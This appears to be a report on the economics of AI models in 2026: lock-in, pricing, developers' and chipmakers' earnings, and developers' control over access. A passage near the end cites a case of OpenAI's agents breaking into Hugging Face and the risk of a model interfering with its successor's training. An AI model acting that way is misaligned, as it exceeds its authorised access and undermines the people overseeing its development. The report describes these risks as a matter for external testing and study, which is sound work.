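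Much of the experience deployers gain with one supplier's model seems to carry over to another's. Cursor's private test, CursorBench, works with any supplier's model, and a hospital that has cleaned its records can reuse them. Prompts carry over less well, since rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can change which model does best.

Other changes to the assumptions can also remove the trap. In the example, it disappears if the incumbent's published material is only two-thirds as useful for adapting the rival's model. In a similar example with a high fee of 2.25, adding a running cost equal to 5% of the deployer's revenue turns the loss at $k = 0.26$ into a gain.

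If the rival must pay to enter the market, the effect of a full-openness rule depends on the entry cost. When entry is cheap, the trap can widen because society bears the cost of an entry that the incumbent would otherwise have prevented. When entry is moderately expensive, the incumbent in the main example would, without the rule, restrict openness to keep the rival out and then charge the high fee. The rule lets the rival in and raises welfare even after subtracting the entry cost.

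The rule in the model goes further than most actual disclosure laws. It requires the developer to publish material that anyone can reuse, whereas a law may require only documents for regulators or a summary of the training data, which would help a rival much less.

### Vertical integration

The incumbent and deployer could avoid arguing over the fee by merging, as when the data company Databricks bought the model developer MosaicML in 2023. Xu and colleagues find that a merger encourages adaptation by removing the internal fee, and leaves the company no reason to restrict openness. But in the main version of their analysis, the merged company commits to its own model and can't use a rival model that would be cheaper to adapt.

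Integration therefore works best when learning is strong, because the company gains a lot from staying with one model. When learning is weak, the company gives up a better alternative for little benefit. The incumbent and deployer may want to merge even when integration reduces welfare. With the same fees and costs as before and $k = 0.15$, integration raises their combined profit from 43.4 to 45.9, so they would want to merge. But welfare falls from 154.2 to 138.7, because users get a worse product in the second period and the rival loses its customer.

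In this example, the merger is profitable for the two companies once $k$ exceeds about 0.124 but raises welfare only above about 0.176. Between those values, a competition authority would have good reason to object. One possible remedy is to let part of the merged business use the rival's model. This reduces the harm if the company takes up the option, but it may keep everything on its own model even when switching would be better for society.

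### Subsidies

Governments sometimes subsidize AI to encourage more companies to use it. Xu and colleagues consider a subsidy for each unit of model use. If the fee stayed the same, the deployer would pay less and invest more in adaptation. But the subsidy could make high-fee strategies more attractive to the incumbent, which would still collect the full fee on the additional use.

In this case, the low fee is 0.8 and the subsidy is 0.5. At $k = 0.185$, the incumbent would choose Dominate without the subsidy and charge 0.8. With the subsidy, it chooses Defend and charges 2.5, so the deployer pays 2.0 after government help, 2.5 times what it would pay without the subsidy. Openness falls from 0.64 to 0.38 and first-period adaptation from 3.43 to 2.08, while the incumbent's profit rises from 9.6 to 11.7. Welfare falls even before counting the public money spent.

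Like the openness trap, this reversal occurs only within a narrow range of learning strengths, with $k$ between about 0.180 and 0.187. When $k$ is between about 0.050 and 0.066, the subsidy moves the incumbent from Defend to Harvest, and both developers, the deployer and users all gain, though the gains may be worth less than the subsidy costs. At other values of $k$, the incumbent keeps its strategy and adaptation increases. A government could make harmful price rises less likely by attaching conditions to the subsidy, but it would have to monitor openness as well as fees, because a developer that cannot raise fees can restrict openness instead.

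Qian and colleagues reach different conclusions about subsidies because they include competition between deployers. In their model, one developer sells fine-tuning and inference to two companies with competing products. Subsidising computing helps consumers only when the costs of computing and preparing data are fairly low. When those costs are high, policies that strengthen price competition work better. When they are low, such policies fail because lower prices give deployers less reason to invest in fine-tuning.

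In this model, stronger competition over quality always helps consumers but moves profit from deployers to the developer. When cheaper computing lowers the developer's costs, the developer always gains, but deployers may lose profit because each deployer can now afford to improve its product and has to keep up with the other.

### Do deployers really depend on one model?

Each deployer in Xu and colleagues' main model uses one supplier at a time. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), a larger study that also used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, found that the share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. But most firms that used several models sent over 90% of their usage to one.

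The one-model assumption is therefore better than it first looks, at least for 2025. Even light use of a second model may still give a deployer some bargaining power, because the deployer can test that model and gain experience with it before needing to switch.

There is also evidence that users tend to stay with the same developer or model. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* summarises research showing that demand for a new model rarely comes from users of another developer's models. For example, Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic's new Sonnet models mainly replaced older Sonnet models on OpenRouter. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that customers of hosted open-weight models kept using older versions after new ones came out.

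Learning-based lock-in would produce these patterns, but so would customers choosing the developer whose models best suit their work. Other evidence suggests that lock-in is not strong. In 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point, and the ten most-used models at the end of the year had held only 20% of the market four months earlier. But new customers may account for some of that turnover, and OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy.

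The rapid turnover also casts doubt on the assumption that the rival's model is equally capable. A deployer may switch to a much better model even though it has to relearn a lot, or it may stay with its current model because the new one is worse, even if it isn't locked in.

Customers who switch models have to learn how to use the new one and also pay a direct price, but that price can be small. When a customer sends the same long text repeatedly, the developer can cache a processed copy and charge less for it. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared the cost of staying with a DeepSeek model that had a 100,000-token history in its cache with the cost of sending that history to a Qwen model for the first time. Moving cost about 25 times as much, but if DeepSeek's cache was empty too, Qwen was 44% cheaper. A customer who moves therefore loses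 a temporary discount and can build up another with the new supplier. Longer-lasting lock-in is more likely to come from deployers' own software, skills or contracts than from these charges.

### Do they bargain, and can the developer do without them?

Most deployers pay posted prices instead of negotiating a revenue share. Demirer and colleagues describe how suppliers set prices per million tokens, with different rates for text the customer sends, text the model generates and text already in a cache. These prices are closer to Xu and colleagues' per-use fee than to Laufer and colleagues' bargain. A deployer that makes each use worth more to its customers, without using more tokens, keeps all the extra revenue, whereas under revenue sharing it would keep only a fraction. Revenue sharing is more relevant to large partnerships, such as those between cloud companies and developers.

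A deployer can still refuse a posted price, so the developer has to allow for this when setting it. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, considers a proprietary developer facing a cheap open model. Customers who value AI least take the open model and those who value it most stay, so the developer does best by cutting prices for those in the middle. Each customer in the middle gets a lower price because the others could leave, and none of them has to negotiate for it.

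The same analysis interprets simple per-token prices as a sign that developers care more about adoption than about short-term profit. That priority resembles Dominate, but the prices are weak evidence for it, because developers that undercut one another to win today's customers would also charge low prices, even if learning played no role.

Open weights are a more serious problem for the openness trap. Xu and colleagues assume that the deployer pays the incumbent to run the model, and leave out other hosting companies. But once the weights are public, other companies can offer the same model. Demirer and colleagues found more than 20 suppliers for some open models, and competition among them pushes prices down. A deployer could change supplier and keep all its experience with the model, so an incumbent that responded to a full-openness law by raising its fee fivefold would probably lose the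 deployer at once. The trap is therefore more plausible for rules about documentation and tools than for rules that require developers to release weights.

Laufer and colleagues' assumption that the generalist needs the specialist is also doubtful when the generalist can sell a competing product, as Anthropic and OpenAI do in programming. In the simple case, a generalist able to serve the field alone would invest 0.5 and earn 0.25. No revenue split would give it more, so it would refuse every offer, even though equal shares would produce a combined profit of 0.375. If the specialist paid it 0.1 in advance and they then shared revenue equally, the generalist would earn 0.2875 and the specialist 0.0875, so both would gain from the deal. Without such a payment, the specialist gets nothing unless it can do something the generalist can't, such as train on hospital records.

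We can't tell from either model how strong lock-in is, because nobody has measured $k$ and $\hat{k}$ well enough to use them. Xu and colleagues propose an experiment in which comparable teams get different amounts of practice with one pretrained model, then adapt either that model or a rival's to the same standard. Suppose a task takes an unpractised team 12 days with either model, and practice reduces this to 10 days with the familiar model and 11 with the rival's. Efficiency would rise by 20% with the familiar model and 9% with the rival's, so nearly half of the benefit would carry over, far more than the openness trap allows.

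## Which firms have earned the money so far?

Nvidia, the company furthest from the user, is the clearest winner so far. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sold, was 74.8%. Operating profit, after research, sales and administration, was $77.5 billion. Net income, which also takes account of tax and investments, was $65.3 billion.

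The best evidence about a developer is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public. An amendment on 2 November added unaudited third-quarter results, and *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the main figures. Subtracting the second-quarter figures from the first-half figures gives those for the first quarter.

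| Company and period in 2026 | Revenue | Operating result | Result per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, quarter to 25 October | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion profit | 67 cents |
| Anthropic, January to March | $4.7 billion | $1.7 billion loss | −35 cents |
| Anthropic, April to June | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion profit | 8 cents |
| Anthropic, July to September | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion loss | −3 cents |

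Today's users of AI models are not paying for most of Nvidia's chips. Even if OpenAI had earned its September rate for a whole quarter, it and Anthropic would have had combined revenue of about $29 billion, little more than 25% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Some of the other chips go to smaller developers or do older kinds of work, such as choosing advertisements. Cloud companies are also buying chips years ahead of demand, using borrowed money and profits from their other businesses. Nvidia has already made its profit on those chips, but the buyers may never make a profit from using them.

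### One dollar from user to chipmaker

Suppose a programmer pays a deployer one dollar for help with code, and the deployer spends 50 cents on Anthropic's models, which it buys through a cloud company. The 50 cents is an assumption, because most deployers are private companies and public information about their margins usually comes from leaks or from investors with a financial motive.

A deployer's gross margin can depend heavily on which model it uses. If a deployer charged $3 for a task on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, and paid the published price of $2.81 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, its margin would be 6%. If it instead used Cursor's Composer 2.5, which scores similarly, and the task cost $0.44 to run, its margin would be 85%. A margin reported for Cursor is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its mix of models. Since August, SpaceX's results have also included Cursor's.

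The cloud company takes about 8 of the 50 cents next. Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of the sales it makes through them, according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*. Anthropic then pays for computing to answer the programmer's request and train its next models. Sean (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that computing took about 58 cents of every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, which comes to another 29 cents here. That leaves Anthropic 13 cents for researchers, sales staff and everything else.

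If half of the 29 cents eventually went to Nvidia, it would receive 14.5 cents and keep nearly 10 as operating profit. The half is also an assumption, and a generous one for some of Anthropic's work. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost, but rent also has to cover electricity and the cloud company's profit. Anthropic also runs some models on Google's and Amazon's own chips, and Nvidia earns nothing from that work.

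The cloud company's profit is the hardest to see because Amazon and Google publish results for their cloud businesses as a whole, including storage and ordinary web hosting. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also own stakes in Anthropic, compete with it and buy its models, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). A cloud company can therefore gain from the programmer's dollar by selling access to the model, renting out the computers it runs on and owning shares in its developer.

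### What Anthropic keeps

Anthropic's first-half accounts show revenue of $16.3 billion, an operating loss of $693 million and a net loss of $80.7 billion. The net loss is a poor measure of how the business performed. Investors had lent Anthropic money through notes that they could convert into shares. As the company's value rose, so did the value of the notes, and accounting rules count that rise as a loss even though the company paid out no cash.

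Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash over those six months, and it spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment. Tully also gives an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion, which excludes employees' pay in shares. That adjustment is useful for judging whether Anthropic can pay its bills, but less useful for working out who has earned the money, because employees have earned some of it.

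The cost of serving customers was small relative to revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts it at $2.4 billion for the half-year, up 135% from a year earlier, while revenue rose fourteenfold. If that figure includes all direct costs, the gross margin rose from roughly 12% to 85% in a year. Deducting a 16% commission on half of the sales would lower it to about 77%, still slightly above Nvidia's.

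Anthropic spends nearly all of this on research. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs, and attributes them to research and development. That figure probably includes the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers. Anthropic's whole computing bill was $5.6 billion in the second quarter, and Tully's account implies that it was below revenue in the first, so the half-year total should be under $10.4 billion, which is less than the two costs combined. If the $9.7 billion does include the $2.4 billion, about $7.3 billion went on research, three times as much as on serving customers.

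Two unusual costs explain the return to a loss in the third quarter. Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. It also spent $5.0 billion on computing rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. If long contracts had been a third cheaper, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion. In a shortage, companies with spare chips can charge enough to take a developer's profit for the quarter.

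### OpenAI's corrected run rate

A run rate is usually one month's revenue multiplied by 12. Start-ups like it because it makes a fast-growing company look larger than its past year's sales would. In September 2026 several news organisations reported that OpenAI's run rate was approaching $70 billion. In October the figure was almost $50 billion, although OpenAI had not lost any customers.

The larger figure for OpenAI's revenue came from an attempt to copy Anthropic's accounting (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). Anthropic includes the cloud companies' cut in its revenue and then lists it as an expense, while OpenAI excludes the cut on some of its sales. Both methods follow US accounting rules and leave the developer with the same amount of cash.

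Differences in accounting explain only a small part of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion. If half of Anthropic's sales still went through cloud partners, as they did in 2025, subtracting those partners' commissions would lower its revenue to about $10.6 billion.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI had narrowed by September, when OpenAI was earning roughly $4.2 billion a month. Anthropic averaged $5.7 billion a month over the third quarter, or $5.2 billion without commissions. OpenAI's figures come from an unnamed source describing what the company told investors, and OpenAI has not published accounts like Anthropic's. Without a comparable operating result for OpenAI, it is unclear whether it keeps more or less of each dollar than Anthropic does.

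Anthropic's run rate also requires careful interpretation. Sources told Reuters that it passed $65 billion in July and that they expected it to reach $100 billion by the end of the year. Third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is only $68 billion, which suggests that sales grew little between July and September.

### What Anthropic has promised to spend

Reports of Anthropic's computing commitments range from under $500 billion to more than $900 billion. The October filing left the total blank, so reporters added up the contracts themselves and didn't all count the same ones.

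| Total | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $517 billion | The Information, before the filing | Computing deals signed in 11 months |
| $475 billion, or up to $750 billion | Kahn | Cloud purchases alone, or with leases of chips added |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini | Deals worth $417 billion that start in 2026 or 2027, plus an estimate for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 |
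| $630 billion | Tully | Seven service agreements and equipment leases, about 70% of them non-cancellable by value |
| Roughly $800 billion | Mowshowitz | Computing commitments, rounded |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | Purchase commitments and leases signed up to and after 30 September, nearly all for computing |
| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | Purchase and lease obligations, updated |

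The $518 billion figure that also circulated is probably a version of The Information's count. The amendments are the best guide because Anthropic added up the total itself, but they may be incomplete. Sean notes that the table of obligations omits additional Google computing for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic expects to cost $125 billion to $150 billion. If the overall total omits it too, the full sum is over a trillion dollars.

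These sums are spread over almost two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the payment schedule from the second amendment. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, a total of $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. After the first year, payments would average about $117 billion a year through 2030. To keep computing at the same share of revenue as in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic would need annual sales of over $240 billion.

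Much of the money is due regardless of demand. Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110.0 billion to Amazon, and must pay the difference if it uses less. It owes Microsoft at least $44.9 billion but can cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver. SpaceX's deals are worth up to another $120.5 billion.

Anthropic's customers have committed to far less spending than Anthropic has. About 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than a sixth of what it owes for computing in a single year. Anthropic has mostly given up the option to cut back its own spending, and its suppliers benefit from that commitment as well as from the spending itself.

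Anthropic is in no immediate danger. It held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before receiving any money from the share offering. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expects to beat nine times out of ten. But a developer that prepares for slow growth risks running short of chips, which proved expensive in the third quarter.

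Anthropic is also trying to pay the cloud companies less. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners provide the buildings and power, while Anthropic itself leases the computing equipment for $125.2 billion over five years. This could reduce how much it contributes to the cloud companies' profit, but Anthropic would bear more of the risk that the equipment sits idle. It would also still depend partly on Google and Amazon, which may provide up to $35 billion of the financing.

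Shareholders have gained much more than the company has earned. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares ended their first day of trading at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). That rise added roughly $250 billion to the company's value, about 15 times its third-quarter revenue. The increase reflects investors' expectations of future profits, and Anthropic can use it to pay for chips only by selling more shares.

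### Are models becoming commodities?

A commodity is a product that buyers choose on price because they do not care who made it. If models were commodities, prices would fall towards running costs, as in the price war that Korinek and Vipra describe, and the cheapest suppliers would win most of the revenue.

Roodman estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, and cheap Chinese open-weight models account for most of the activity on OpenRouter. But customers who move to each new model may still pay as much as before and get better work for it. On CursorBench, Anthropic's Fable 5 cost 21 times as much per task as OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna, a difference that could not last if buyers saw the two as interchangeable.

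The cheapest suppliers have not earned the most revenue. China's six leading AI firms together earned only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers Anthropic had a year ago now spend about nine times as much with it, and it charges them several times what it costs to serve them. These figures count against the simple version of the argument that models are a commodity.

A more careful version fits the accounts much better. Developers may compete mainly through research, with each spending what it earns from today's model on developing a better one for next year. They would then have high gross margins and little or no operating profit, as Anthropic does. Anthropic could not keep its gross margin for long if it cut research, because rivals would soon sell the same performance for much less.

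Third-quarter results give some support to this view. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47%, after more than doubling in the previous quarter. Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth partly to a period of weaker models, when customers disliked several of Anthropic's Opus releases and OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Summer holidays may also have reduced use, and a single quarter is limited evidence.

Anthropic warns investors that it may have to cut prices, and it already offers lower rates to businesses that commit to a minimum spend over several years. If usage and costs had stayed the same, a 20% price cut in the third quarter would have increased its operating loss from $0.6 billion to about $4 billion.

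If models become cheap and plentiful, the profit should go to whichever firm controls something still scarce. Over the past year that firm has been Nvidia, whose gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% while its revenue doubled. Falling model prices needn't hurt a chipmaker if they lead people to use models much more.

### Are developers taking over applications?

The rival claim is that developers will sell finished products themselves and push deployers out. A developer that sold the programming tool in the earlier example would collect the whole dollar instead of 50 cents, although it would also have to pay for design, sales and support. If the claim is right, a growing share of developers' revenue should come from their own applications, deployers' margins should shrink, and the strongest deployers should start to train models or sell themselves to a developer.

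Cursor both made its own models, which reduced its dependence on suppliers that were also competitors, and later sold itself to SpaceX, which turned it into Grok Build. But the case only partly fits the claim, because SpaceX paid Cursor's owners for a product that programmers already liked. SpaceX would have had less reason to buy Cursor if it could easily have made an equally good tool.

Programming is also an unusually easy market for developers to enter. Their own staff write code and can judge a coding tool, whereas a tool for hospital notes needs patient records, clinical testing and buyers who trust it. Most of the production teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 had built their own applications on closed models from outside suppliers. The interviews predate many of the latest products, but they show that developers were then earning money from deployers without replacing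 them.

Anthropic's published figures do not settle which firms have earned the money. The number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year with it rose from 950 to over 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Some are deployers that resell its models inside their own products, and others are ordinary businesses whose staff use Anthropic's applications directly. Businesses with usage-based fees provide 80% of its revenue, but both kinds of customer may pay this way, so most of that money could come from either group.

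The two claims are also less opposed than they seem. A developer that expects its models to become interchangeable has a strong reason to move into applications, where customers' habits and stored work make them slower to leave. It then competes with businesses that buy its models, and they can switch to a rival at short notice. Investors would need developers to report sales of their own applications separately from sales to deployers to measure how far this has gone. OpenAI is also preparing to go public, and its prospectus would be a natural place to start reporting them separately.

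## Who decides who may use, study or change a model?

Either a customer or a developer can end the relationship at short notice. If a deployer uses a model through an API, the developer can change the terms after the deployer has built a product. The developer doesn't have to recover the weights, because the deployer never had them.

### Control through an API

The table lists the developer's main means of control and the responses open to a deployer.

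| Means of control | What the developer does | What a deployer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Raises the price per token, or charges extra for some features | Send easy requests to a cheaper model, or commit to a minimum spend for lower rates |
| Usage rules | Forbids some uses in the contract | Negotiate an exception, or use another supplier for that work |
| Identity and country limits | Turns customers away because of their location, their owners or missing proof of identity | Supply the proof, or buy from a developer without the limit |
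| Rate limits | Caps how much a customer can use in a minute or a few hours | Delay work that can wait, reserve capacity, or spread requests over several suppliers |
| Retirement | Switches off an old version | Test the replacement before the deadline |
| Default behaviour | Trains the model to refuse some requests, or adds filters | Reword the instructions, ask for different settings, or send those requests to another model |
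| Refusal of service | Closes an account or stops selling to a company | Buy the same model through a cloud company, keep a second supplier ready, or go to court |

Most of these responses work only if the deployer has some warning and a good alternative. Changes in default behaviour can be the hardest to spot. A price rise appears on the bill, but if new training makes a model refuse a few requests it used to answer, the deployer will notice only by continuing to test the model. A private evaluation like CursorBench is useful for this testing as well as for choosing a supplier.

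Developers also control who may change a model. OpenAI used that control when it closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers.

Rate limits matter most when computing is scarce. Suppose the invented hospital may use a million tokens a minute and each clinical note takes 10,000. It can process 100 notes a minute, so if 500 consultations end at noon, the last note arrives five minutes later. That delay is tolerable for notes but would be very frustrating for a programmer waiting on every edit. In 2026 Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on its programming tool, Claude Code, for paying users when it gained a new computing cluster, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*. The article suggests that the shortage may also explain other unpopular changes, such as removing Claude Code from cheap plans. The timing makes the link between capacity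 and rate limits convincing, but the explanation for the other changes is a guess about Anthropic's motives.

### Windsurf loses its direct supply

In June 2025, Anthropic cut nearly all the Claude 3.x capacity that it sold directly to Windsurf, a programming tool that competed with Cursor. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). It could buy some capacity from other companies that ran the same models, but not enough for its existing users. Windsurf removed direct access for free users, who could still connect their own Anthropic accounts, and cut its price for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter.

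Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because OpenAI was reportedly buying the company. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Kaplan also said that computing capacity was short and that Anthropic wanted to save it for lasting partnerships.

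After OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, agreed to buy the company instead. A few days later, by 16 July, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. This sequence supports Kaplan's account that ownership mattered most, although Anthropic may also have had more computing capacity to sell by then.

Windsurf had done much of what a prudent deployer should do by offering several developers' models and having more than one source for Claude. This kept the product running, but some customers wanted Claude in particular. The American Bazaar reported that Ronald Mannak, a start-up founder and Windsurf customer, moved to Cursor because Claude 4 was easier to use there. A second supplier fully protects a deployer only if the deployer's customers see the two models as interchangeable.

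### Customers with Chinese owners

Anthropic already refused to sell in China and other unsupported regions. On 4 September 2025, it extended the restriction to companies whose ownership puts them under the control of such a region, wherever they operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in those regions. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company would therefore lose access even if all its staff and customers were in Singapore. The 50% figure is an example of control, so a smaller stake might also count.

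One of Anthropic's reasons for the rule is that Chinese law can compel a company to share data or help the intelligence services, even if its managers object. Anthropic also worried that these customers would use Claude to improve their own models through distillation. This second reason is commercial as well as political, because preventing distillation protects Anthropic from competitors. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect. A subsidiary with harmless products could see the rule as punishment for what its owner might do, and it can't regain access by changing its own conduct.

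Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called this the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. The ownership test may have been new, but limits by country already existed. RTÉ noted that OpenAI's products were also unavailable in China, which had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own models. Some people in China still reached ChatGPT or Claude through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

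A determined customer can get around such a rule. Anthropic later accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of collecting answers from Claude on a large scale, which suggests that country limits had not kept Chinese developers out. An ownership rule probably works better on large companies that need a contract, an invoice and their lawyers' permission than on someone willing to open accounts under other names.

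### The Pentagon demands any lawful use

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had far more power to contest a developer's rules than Windsurf did. The department began using Claude for military operations in 2024, according to a court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

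Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts the events described in the later court opinion. In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a supply chain risk, and three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

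Anthropic described its objection as narrow. In a March statement, it said that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Before the formal decision, it had warned that the designation would set "a dangerous precedent for any American company that negotiates with the government".

The department's case was about whether it could rely on Claude. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that the two sides had argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He accepted that a company may criticise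 the government and turn down its business, but objected to a critical supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had retaliated unlawfully. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that she found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. On 25 September, a Washington appeals court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found that the department had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic supported more regulation of AI.

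The courts reached different results partly because the cases differed in scope. The appeals court considered Claude's exclusion from the department's own supply chain under a 2018 law. The California case also covered much wider orders. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these as requiring every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banning defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. But the courts also disagreed about the government's motive, which the difference in scope cannot explain.

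Krumins and Ligon (2026) report in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

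The Pentagon's complaint is a version of the Stanford group's 2021 warning about government agencies that depend on a company's model. But the group was worried about accountability to citizens, whom a ban on mass surveillance is meant to protect. Whether a developer's rules make a government more or less accountable depends on the rule.

An ordinary deployer that dislikes a usage rule can accept it or stop using the model. The department could also order its contractors to stop using Claude in its systems. Anthropic still kept its two bans, and its total revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the designation. It could afford to lose this customer, but a smaller supplier that depended on military contracts might have given in.

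### Staged release and Claude Mythos Preview

Windsurf, the Chinese-owned companies and the Pentagon all wanted models that Anthropic was already selling. Developers also decide who gets a model before it goes on general sale.

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and looks for problems before each new step. It might start with its own staff, then admit a few outside testers, then selected customers, and finally anyone with an API account. At each step more people try the model in more ways, and the developer can still fix it, add safeguards or withdraw it. It loses that control if it publishes the weights. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-3 was an early example of a staged release.

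Anthropic took a cautious form of this approach with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. It held the model back from general sale because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems first, and later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

The security argument for giving defenders a model first depends on timing. A model that finds a flaw in a widely used program can help someone repair it or attack everyone who runs it. An attacker can act within hours, but a defender has to write a repair, check it and persuade users to install it. If that takes three months, giving defenders the model three months early could remove the attackers' advantage for the flaws the defenders find. A head start of two weeks would help much less. Withholding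 the model from others also works only until another developer releases an equally capable one.

However, the chosen organisations are likely to be those that already have money and good security staff. A small hospital benefits when a partner repairs an operating system that the hospital also uses, but this does not fix the booking system that a local company wrote for it. Early partners also learn how to work with the model before their competitors can try it, and this kind of experience is valuable in Xu and colleagues' model. Most countries were also not included in the extension.

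The fairness argument is strongest against letting the developer choose who gets early access, because a developer that sells to some candidates and competes with others has reasons besides security for picking one over another. In 2021 the Stanford group proposed that a neutral board decide instead, which would deal with this problem without giving attackers the model any sooner. But a board would be slower, and it would need to understand both the model and the software at risk.

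A developer can also keep its strongest model for its own staff. Outsiders cannot misuse the model, but they cannot examine it either, and the developer may use it to speed up its own research. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, for example if a model interferes with the training of its successor. Its main example is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Outside testers usually get the final version of a model, but this problem arose much earlier in development, so a test just before release could not have caught it.

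### What developers disclose

Outsiders can send prompts to a developer's finished models and study the answers. They usually can't see the training data, earlier versions of the models or records of how staff use them, so they depend on what the developer publishes about these.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about the resources that went into a model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The drop nearly erased the gains of 2024, when the average rose by 21 points and every company that had been scored the year before improved, according to Stanford CRFM. Those gains were very uneven, with AI21 Labs rising by 50 points and OpenAI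 by one.

Part of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since the 2025 edition used new criteria and added companies such as xAI. The 2025 edition is therefore better evidence of how little companies disclose now than of how much any one of them has changed.

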